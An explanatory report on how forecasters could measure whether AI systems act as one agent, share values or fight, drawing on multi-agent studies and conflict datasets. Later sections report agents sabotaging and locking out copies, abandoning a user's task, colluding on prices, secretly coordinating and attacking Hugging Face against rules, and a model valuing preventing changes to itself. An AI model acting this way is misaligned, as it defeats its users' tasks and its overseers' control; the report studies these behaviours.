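Triplets of agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups whose agents thought about each other. These agents also developed the most distinct roles. But triplets predicted the error barely better than the best pair did, which Riedl takes to mean that the agents were mostly aligning with the group's feedback.

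The synergy results are less stable. In the main analysis, which sorted guesses into two categories, the third condition had the fewest groups with significant pair synergy. With three categories and the simple-program baseline, the third condition was the only one that passed. A forecasting question about which kind of prompt produces the most synergy could therefore resolve differently depending on how the researcher sorted the guesses.

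The whole-group measure also can't reliably classify a single group. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on it, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence is strong only when the results from hundreds of groups are combined.

Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions, so coordination didn't clearly make the groups more successful, either. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the game, where agents need both a common goal and different roles.

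Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept alternating between high and low. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile their own search with the confusing feedback. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the study used only one game. Riedl chose it because it requires complementary behaviour, so synergy may be easier to find there than in ordinary work.

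### Synergy and unity

Synergy can't serve directly as a measure of unity. In a 2026 successor paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas note that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. A million copies that carried out one plan in perfect unison would therefore have no synergy. Riedl and Rosas distinguish integration as oneness, which appears as redundancy, from integration as cooperation, which appears as synergy.

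Redundancy alone doesn't show that many instances act as one agent either. A million thermostats with the same setting would respond the same way to a cold night, but nobody would call them one agent. Synergy can also appear without a unified agent in the relevant sense. Riedl and Rosas describe evidence for it between parts of a single language model and between humans and the AIs that help them, but a person and a chatbot who solve a physics problem together are still separate agents.

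The researcher also chooses the parts, outcome and timescale. Riedl and Rosas accept this and recommend justifying the choices by theory and checking whether the result still holds under different choices. In response to the objection that simpler measures would be enough, they say that researchers can keep using those measures and that the decomposition clarifies what each one captures. This is a reasonable defence of the method for research, but a forecasting question would have to fix every choice in advance.

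A full decomposition is also hard to scale, because the number of terms grows from 4 with two agents to more than 7 million with six. Researchers can limit themselves to pairs, but a million copies form about 500 billion pairs, so they would have to sample them. Measuring pairs could also miss coordination that appears only in larger groups.

An intervention would give better evidence. In the guessing game, an experimenter could force one agent to guess 10 too high every round and see whether the others lowered their guesses to compensate. Independent agents would also guess lower after hearing "too high", so the experimenter would have to compare the agents' response with that of Riedl's simple programs. Outside the laboratory, an experimenter could shut down or redirect part of a fleet and see whether the rest took over its work without new orders. That would show only that the fleet was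 organised, since an ordinary company also replaces absent staff. A resolver would still need to know who gave the instructions.

### Merger by agreement

AIs with different origins and goals could also become one agent by agreement. Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to reach agreements that minimise conflict and leave each at least as well off as fighting or competing would have. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) describes an ideal version in which the AIs read each other's code, negotiate how much control over the future each will have, and adopt a single utility function that reflects the deal. A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent values them.

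Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20. The first has a 60% chance of winning everything that remains. Its expected gain from war is 0.6 × 80 = 48, and the second's is 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any division that gives the first more than 48 and the second more than 32 is better for both than war. If they equally split the 20 units they save by not fighting, they get 58 and 42. They could write this division into a treaty or build a joint successor that values their original goals in proportions that lead to the same division.

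*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes merging as one way for AIs to coordinate more easily than humans can. When a critic pointed out that developers already merge models by combining their weights, Barnett replied that this is very different from creating an agent that pursues a combination of two agents' values. A neural network may have no separate component that contains its values, which would make the terms of a merger hard to write down and even harder to check.

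The best-known fictional example is Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design Consensus-1 to replace them both. It pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, though the governments present it as a way to keep the peace. A published treaty would be good evidence that the two systems had a common successor, but poor evidence of its goals.

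The scenario also shows why the unit of counting matters. Chinese spies steal an earlier American model, Agent-2. If the Chinese AI descended from Agent-2, a count by pretraining run could treat it and its American rival as one AI before the two had agreed to anything.

To resolve a question about a merger, inspectors would have to distinguish it from an alliance:

| Evidence | Alliance | Merger |
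| --- | --- | --- |
| The original AIs | Keep running | A common successor replaces them |
| The weights on each side | Can differ | Match, or come from one jointly controlled system |
| A change in relative power | Can lead to new terms | Doesn't reopen the original bargain |
| A conflict between the old goals | Each AI may favour its own | Both sites apply the same compromise |
| Withdrawal | A party can leave | No separate party remains to leave |

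Inspectors could check the weights by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. Matching hashes would prove that both sides had the same file, but not which file each side was running or what goals it had. To determine that, inspectors would need access to the hardware and a set of test cases in which the original AIs would have disagreed. They would also need to confirm that neither side had kept a copy of its old system.

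If Barnett is right that coordination grows gradually, AIs should make limited agreements long before anything like Consensus-1 exists. For example, two AIs might jointly control one data centre or share a budget that neither can withdraw from alone. Forecasters could track any agreements that were public, but AIs might keep others secret, so the absence of a known treaty would be weak evidence that they were still independent.

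A singleton doesn't require a full merger. In the pact test world, which has a singleton, the AIs keep their own weights and goals. Inspectors would find no common successor, so a question about mergers would resolve No.

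## Measuring whether AI systems share values

AIs that already wanted the same things would have little need to merge or sign a pact. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thinks advanced AIs are likely to want the same things, because most will probably come from a few training runs or from separate runs that use nearly the same methods.

### Hubinger's argument for homogeneity

Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license the system than to train their own. Some will train their own anyway, such as a government that doesn't trust a foreign supplier, but they will probably copy a method that has already worked because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could pass on the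 older system's goals.

Hubinger therefore expects advanced AIs to be about equally aligned with human intentions, whether well or poorly, and to cooperate easily. Hubinger still considers a multipolar outcome quite plausible, with many organisations holding power while their AIs are basically the same.

One commenter supported the argument with the example of fighter planes. In the First World War, almost all of them were slow biplanes covered in cloth, and in the Second they were metal monoplanes. The Spitfire, the Me 109 and the Zero came from three different countries but differed only in details, perhaps because rivals quickly drop any design that falls behind. Another commenter replied that this depends on the reference class, since fighter planes are alike but vehicles in general are not. The example is also limited because Spitfires and Me 109s fought on opposite sides despite their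 similar designs.

Another critic argued that people should always specify what they expect to be homogeneous. This critic expected AIs to have similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and thought alignment depended heavily on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly changes which task it does rather than its goals. One commenter expected failed training to produce more or less random goals, so that two misaligned AIs would rarely share them. Hubinger instead expects the same training method to repeatedly produce the same simple substitutes for the intended goal.

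### Turning choices into a utility function

Researchers can partly test whether AI systems share values by comparing the preferences of models from different developers. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to choose the most informative ones.

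They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the AI chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1.0, *y* has 0.2 and each has a variance of 0.5, the AI should choose *x* about 79% of the time. When the fitted numbers correctly predict choices that played no part in the fitting, the preferences are coherent. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

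Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. More capable models tended to have more similar utilities, and utilities varied less among models of similar ability as that ability increased. They suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, AIs could end up with similar values even when their developers train them separately, which would strengthen Hubinger's case.

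It is harder to say how similar is similar enough. As with Arena scores, only the differences between utilities mean anything, so adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, but it does change the cosine. Suppose one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them −1, 0 and 1. Their similarity is −1. Add 10 to everything, and it becomes

(11 × 9 + 10 × 10 + 9 × 11) / (11² + 10² + 9²) = 298 / 302 ≈ 0.99.

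Subtracting each model's average first solves this problem, but a forecasting question would have to require this step. The choice of outcomes also matters. Models widely agree that saving a life is better than receiving money and that receiving money is better than owing it, so a list full of such comparisons will make any two models look alike.

The highest published figures for agreement between models come from a different kind of test. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each answer option reflected a different one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. They counted how often ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose answers reflecting each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people, the correlations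 ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast is partly an effect of sample size. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered about 107, so an individual's rate for a value chosen 10% of the time has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues averaged over the people, the human profile matched the models' average at 0.99. The models may share an ordinary person's idea of good advice. Two models can have identical profiles and still disagree on many questions, because a profile records only how often each value won overall.

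*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared leading models with types of people in the World Values Survey and found that most were closest to the same type, which accounts for only 10.5% of respondents.

### Preferences that change with the task

Critics have found that a model's stated preferences depend on how someone asks. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking a moral question in several phrasings reveals contradictions that don't appear with a single phrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task as well as the words. They repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes and five models. The models made each choice with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

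The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when no task was stated. In a related test in which one model ranked countries, changing the task significantly shifted 37% of the comparisons, while paraphrasing shifted only 10%.

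These results weaken precise claims about what a model values more than they weaken the claim that models share values, because a change of task can shift different models in the same direction. All five models in the country test favoured poorer countries in the video script and richer ones when there was no stated task. A fair comparison would therefore give both models the same tasks, and would also check how closely each model's answers on one task match its own answers on another. If a model's school-essay answers match its own Reddit answers at only 0.80, a match of 0.80 with a rival's model is about as high as could be expected.

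A single utility function may also be the wrong summary of a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model's choices can mix several rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a user would pay for flights, flats and hotels. If a model answers $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also answer that the user would pay $50 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers often broke this rule by a wide margin. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own.

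### Similar errors

Answers to factual questions are easier to compare, but two accurate models will agree on most of them because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

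Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

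The random baseline somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Some answer keys are also wrong, so two good models can be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a standard correction:

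corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models agree on 80% of items and chance alone would produce 70%, the result is

(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33.

The models' agreement was 10 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 30, which gives a score of about 0.33. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. On this scale, the two results from Kim and colleagues are 0.40 and 0.34, much closer together than the raw agreement rates of 60% and 42.3%.

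For factual questions, the expected rate of agreement depends on the models' accuracy. Two unrelated models, each right 90% of the time, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities the models give to each option. They too found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

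Preferences have no right answers, so expected agreement has to be calculated from something else, such as how often each model picks each option. If each model picks the more cautious option 82% of the time, two unrelated models would agree on 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of items, which is one way to get the 70% in the example. But the correction then removes the models' common caution, which may be the value they share. If both models always chose the cautious option, the formula would give 0 / 0. A question writer who wants shared caution to count can instead set expected agreement at 50%, as if each model flipped a coin, and the same 80% agreement then gives a score of 0.60.

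### Similar writing

The choice of baseline has also caused a dispute about open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 requests that each had many good answers. It used a program to turn every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

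Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that any two answers to the same request will look similar by this measure. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the settings that Jiang and colleagues tested, 61.2% of all pairs did, which is two to three times the share. The models are therefore more alike than the request alone explains, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Jiang and colleagues now describe that comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

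Nobody knows whether people's answers would be as similar as the models' answers. In responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### From similar answers to shared aims

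Similar output isn't evidence of a shared aim. Two shops' sales bots could write nearly identical pitches while competing for the same customer. Two conspiring AIs might also produce completely different output, if one drafted contracts while the other broke into servers.

Stated preferences are closer to aims, but they may not motivate a model's behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

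Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. The consequences of winning could therefore affect their work, but their own rankings didn't. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-utility outcome in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But naming a painting requires no effort or sacrifice, and neither experiment gave a model the chance to pursue a goal over weeks against opposition, which is the kind of behaviour that matters for a question about power.

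### Shared values without unity

Even AIs with identical and strongly held values could be rivals if, as in Barnett's example, each copy wants resources for itself. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because they have the same form but "I" refers to a different copy each time. A questionnaire can miss the conflict entirely, depending on how it describes the options:

| Options | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Same answer? |
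| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You control the data centre" or "The other copy controls it" | "You" | "You" | yes |
| "Copy 1 controls the data centre" or "Copy 2 controls it" | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | no |

A questionnaire might have 80 items about the world in general and 20 about which copy gets some resource. If the items are worded with "you", the copies agree on all 100. If the items name the copies, they agree on 80. With expected agreement at 70%, as before, this change in wording lowers the corrected score from 1 to 0.33, although the copies have not changed.

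Hubinger's critic made this point against the claim that similar AIs will cooperate easily, and added that humans are also built very much alike and still fail to coordinate. Hubinger accepts that AIs will have indexical preferences, at least insofar as they serve users who have them, but expects similar AIs to handle such conflicts well. An AI that faithfully represents its owner inherits the owner's conflicts. In the shared-model test world, rival states run the same model, and every copy might sincerely value loyalty to its operator. The copies would score nearly the same on most questionnaires but could still fight a war against each other.

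This also limits the kind of singleton that Bostrom thought shared values could produce. It might not matter which powerful AI was in charge if they all wanted the same future for the world, but it would matter a great deal if each wanted to be in charge itself. A singleton also doesn't need shared values, as the pact world shows.

### What a question about shared values must fix

A forecasting question could still usefully ask whether models are converging, as long as nobody reads a Yes as a sign of unity. Its author would have to settle five things in advance:

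1. **The models.** Any model named today will soon be obsolete, so the question needs a rule, such as the most capable model that each of the five largest developers sells on the resolution date. It should also state whether two models built from the same original count separately.
2. **The items.** Developers could train their models on a published list, so the author should keep it secret until use. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the file at the start would let everyone check later that nobody had changed it. The list needs hard trade-offs as well as easy ones, and items that name who gets what.
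3. **The prompts.** Each item should appear in several phrasings, in both orders and within several tasks. The rules also have to cover a model that refuses to choose.
4. **The statistic.** Raw agreement, corrected agreement and cosine similarity can rank the same pairs of models differently. The author has to pick one, define chance or the zero point, and decide whether the average pair or the least similar pair counts.
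5. **The threshold.** A trial with current models, and ideally with people, would show which scores are ordinary. Without one, the author can't know whether 0.5 is remarkable or already out of date.

The number of items limits how precise a question's threshold can be. With 500 independent items and 80% agreement, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Dividing by the 30 points between chance agreement and perfect agreement gives a standard error of 0.06 on the corrected scale. A measured score of 0.33 could then reflect a true score from about 0.22 to 0.45, so a question with a threshold of 0.40 could resolve either way for the same two models. With 5,000 items, the range narrows to about 0.30 to 0.37.

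## Measuring conflict and factions among AI systems

If several AIs hold power and none can overrule the rest, they should sometimes bargain, compete or fight, and outsiders should notice some of it. A record of such clashes would be evidence of a multipolar outcome, and people could compile it without inspecting any AI's values. Political scientists already keep similar records of human conflicts.

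### How Uppsala counts wars

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden publishes a yearly list of the world's armed conflicts. UCDP lists a dispute over government or territory if armed force between two parties, at least one of them a state's government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It classifies the conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 such deaths in a year. The closest model for a clash between AIs is UCDP's separate category for fighting between organised groups when neither is a government, which also has a 25-death threshold.

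Pettersson (2026) describes some odd results of the written rule in the *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*. Thirty deaths between June and September count as a conflict, but thirty between November and February may not, because they could be split so that neither calendar year reaches 25. The threshold also applies separately to each pair of opponents, so if a government fights two rebel groups and each fight kills 20 people in a year, the dataset lists no conflict.

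UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how people apply the rule in four stages. Coders sort through news articles, commonly 50,000 to 80,000 of them, then turn to books and reports by human rights groups. They ask regional experts about anything still unclear, and the programme's directors make the final decision. Cases that probably qualify but lack information on one criterion go on a separate list of unclear cases.

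Most of this would work for AI, including the fixed period, the named pairs of opponents, the trained coders and the list of unclear cases. The death count wouldn't work, because AIs could do enormous damage to each other without killing anyone, and a developer can restart a copy that a rival has shut down. A question writer might instead count hostile acts, such as disabling a rival's systems, destroying its work or locking it out.

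The rule about pairs would need to specify whether a pair is two copies or two companies. Suppose 1,000 copies of one company's model each sabotage a different copy of another company's model. Counting by copy gives 1,000 pairs with one incident each, so none reaches a threshold of 25, while counting by company gives one pair with 1,000 incidents.

UCDP also has to know who did the fighting. It acknowledges that its figures for Mexico's drug cartels are very low, because the cartels don't claim their killings and most of the victims are found dead in the morning. AIs that wanted to avoid being shut down would have at least as much reason not to disclose what they had done.

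### The Rice index

Scholars of parliaments measure unity with the Rice index, which dates from 1924:

Rice index = |Yes − No| / (Yes + No).

A party that splits 90 to 10 scores 80 / 100 = 0.8. Complete agreement scores 1 and an even split scores 0. The index needs only a list of votes, so it is much easier to calculate than Riedl's information measures.

It can also reveal factions. Suppose ten AIs from one developer vote 9 to 1 in favour of a proposal and ten from another vote 9 to 1 against. Each group scores 0.8, but together they split 10 to 10 and score 0. If that pattern held over many votes, it would show two blocs. But the analyst has to choose the groups in advance and could miss a bloc that cuts across developers.

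Cohesion scores make small groups look more united than they are. In *Correcting for Small Group Inflation of Roll-Call Cohesion Scores*, Desposato (2005) imagined members who each independently vote Yes with probability 0.6. On average, a group of three scores 0.52 and a group of ten scores 0.294, while the score for a very large group approaches 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, although every member has the same probability of voting Yes. (Desposato printed 0.456 for the group of three, which omits the case where all three vote No.)

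Desposato's remedy is to compare samples of equal size. If ten AIs split 6 to 4, they score 0.2, but random trios drawn from them score 0.47 on average. The score of a separate group of three AIs should therefore be compared with 0.47 rather than 0.2.

For AI systems, the choice of votes matters more than the size of the group. Copies of a model will agree on most things whether or not they are allied, so a high score is weak evidence of an alliance unless the members had something to gain by voting differently.

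### Favouritism towards the same model family

Researchers have begun to measure factions among AI agents directly. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of openly available models into two games. In one, the group had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the vote, and in the other, it had to agree on whom to remove. Neither game rewarded agents for siding with their own family.

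Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The researchers recorded how often the recipients' next votes matched the sender's, used a standard program to find clusters of agents that agreed, and compared the clusters with the model families. The score for this comparison is about 0 when clusters and families are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. It was 0.02 to 0.08 when agents didn't know each other's families, and 0.24 to 0.76 when they did. Across the consensus tasks, telling agents each other's families also lowered the average success rate from 96% to 81%.

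Del Giudice and colleagues then gave every agent a false family label. The clusters mostly followed the false labels, and they also formed when the labels were only colours. The agents grouped by the labels in the prompt, and hardly at all by their actual model.

Labels also affect whose mistakes a model copies. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a question and the same wrong answer from seven peers. With no group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

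| How the labels divided the peers | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue or green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The drop for peers from another model family was statistically significant, but the rise for peers from the same family wasn't (p = 0.086). When Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, the 13.3% figure fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared.

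In a third experiment, reported in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had them divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When the agents could keep nothing for themselves, they typically gave the insider about 6 points more than the outsider, based on the group label alone. When they could keep points, so that favouring the insider meant giving some up, the gap shrank to about 2. But in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the gap grew by another 3.5 to 8 points when agents had first watched ten rounds in which groups favoured their own.

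Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly throughout. But Astra responded strongly when Chen replaced the real history with an invented one in which the groups were polarised, so a model that is neutral in one society may not be neutral in another.

These results are some evidence against AIs naturally siding with related models, though most of the models were small and little was at stake. They also mean that whoever writes the prompts can create or dissolve a faction. A forecasting question about factions would have to state whether the agents can see each other's labels, and ideally would require a comparison with shuffled labels.

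### The AI Village and Moltbook

Longer-running societies of agents are messier. In the AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, each agent has a virtual computer, a memory file, an email account and access to a group chat, and gets a new goal every one to three weeks. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer while it grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. The agents include models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

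Several disputes arose while the agents were building a role-playing game with a sabotage rule. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to add a reference to an egg to the code without being noticed. DeepSeek's model claimed to have found a hidden egg message in the odd indentation of GPT-5's code. There was none, but the group voted GPT-5 out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Other agents began to doubt their own records, and the agent that had noticed the announcement apologised for spreading unverified information. The group also voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. A human administrator explained the failure the next day, but the agents let the vote stand.

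These disputes were all about what had happened in a game whose rules called for some agents to deceive the others. They show how badly a group of AIs can handle evidence, but not that the models had rival interests of their own.

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026 and soon had more than 100,000 of them. Researchers agree that the agents rarely quarrelled, but their estimates differ widely. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) classified how comments related to the posts they answered and found conflict in 0.01% of cases. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for open antagonism towards another agent and found it in 3.6% of comments under ordinary posts and 13.7% under hostile ones. Even the 3.6% rate is 360 times the rate in *Form Without Function*, although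 the two studies covered the same site over overlapping weeks. A question that asked whether conflict would exceed 1% could resolve either way, depending on the classifier.

The agents also had little opportunity to quarrel. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads, and that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

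### A turf war between copies

Open conflict is easier to study in a laboratory. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers ran three copies of one model on a shared system. They told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The copies soon treated each other as saboteurs and began destroying each other's work and locking each other out.

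The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and sorted the outcomes into four types. A conflict ended by force if one copy shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to a settlement. The remaining conflicts were unresolved. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved.

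Identical weights didn't prevent these fights, which supports Barnett's doubt that copies will automatically unite. The 98% figure also needs careful reading because in some episodes with the Mythos models, one copy won by force before reversing its actions and making peace. A record of endings alone would miss those fights, so coders should log each hostile act as well as the outcome.

A lack of conflict among agents can also be a problem, which an observer looking only for hostility would miss. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents set prices for competing sellers, each with orders to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

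### Whose conflict is it?

When AIs belonging to different companies or states clash, the conflict may be entirely between their owners. UCDP treats the groups that state the incompatible demands as the primary parties to a conflict. By that reasoning, if two states order their AIs to attack each other, the states are the parties and the AIs are their weapons.

The conflict in the turf war was only partly instructed. The people who wrote the instructions set incompatible goals, but nobody asked for sabotage. Anyone classifying such a conflict should therefore record separately who chose the goal and who chose the means. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to settle the conflict with a contest between the programming languages, and the losers abandoned the task their user had given them. This settlement was the clearest departure from instructions in those episodes.

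Outside a laboratory, researchers often can't see the instructions an agent was given. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people configure the agents on Moltbook, so harmful activity there doesn't necessarily reflect an agent's own intent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at regular intervals, but prompting it by hand makes the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean, so an agent that posts every four hours on average with a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

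By this test, 15.3% of the agents with enough posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that had drawn worldwide attention, including manifestos against humanity, and none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. But timing shows only whether someone prompted a post by hand. An owner could write a hostile character and leave it running on a schedule, and Li's method would count the agent as autonomous.

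Better evidence would come from comparing what an AI did with what its owner wanted:

| Evidence | If the conflict is the owners' | If the conflict is the AIs' own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The owner ordered or allowed the attack | The owner had forbidden it |
| An order to stop | The fighting ends | The fighting continues |
| A rerun with the owners' instructions swapped | The models swap sides | Each model keeps its old enemy |
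| Alliances | They follow the owners' agreements | They form across owners without approval |
| Gains | They go to the owner | The AI keeps them, for example as computing power it controls |

The swap works like the false labels in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiment, though investigators could make it only in a simulation of the original clash.

Action against instructions is probably the most practical test, but it isn't conclusive, because AIs also misread instructions and outsiders can hijack them. Suppose 10% of clashes are the AIs' own, and an AI breaks its instructions in 60% of those and in 5% of the owners' conflicts. Given a clash with broken instructions, the chance that it is the AIs' own is

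(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57%.

A second sign, such as ignoring an order to stop, would raise that considerably.

In at least one large real case, AIs have acted against their instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, started communicating with each other in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which broke their task's rules. The agents had some conflicts but mostly cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

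Even this case is mixed, because the agents were still trying to get a passing score on the test OpenAI had set them, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Wijk and colleagues could establish this only because OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts. A resolver judging a clash between two states' AIs would be unlikely to get similar access to either side.

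### What peace would mean

A year without recorded clashes could mean that a singleton keeps order, that several AIs deter each other, or that nobody is watching closely enough. The more likely a quiet year would be without a singleton, the less it should raise the forecast probability that one exists.

Suppose a forecaster gives a singleton a 30% chance and thinks a world with a singleton would look quiet in 95% of years. If monitoring is so poor that a multipolar world would also look quiet in 80% of years, a quiet year raises the forecast only to 34%. If monitoring is good and rivals fight often, so that a multipolar world would look quiet in only 20% of years, a quiet year raises the forecast to 67%.

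Monitors could estimate how many clashes they miss by having a separate team stage some without warning. If the monitors catch 10 of 50 staged clashes, they detect about 20%. If five real clashes then occurred, the monitors would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing them all. At a detection rate of 80%, that chance would be 0.03%. This assumes that real clashes are no harder to spot than staged ones, which is optimistic if the AIs are trying to hide the real ones.

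A singleton and a stable balance of power can both be truly peaceful, so better monitoring wouldn't distinguish them. But a balance should leave other traces, because the AIs or their owners would spend resources on defence, negotiate terms, and renegotiate them when one side became stronger. AIs that expected to be watched might negotiate in secret, as the sellers in the pricing game would have reason to.

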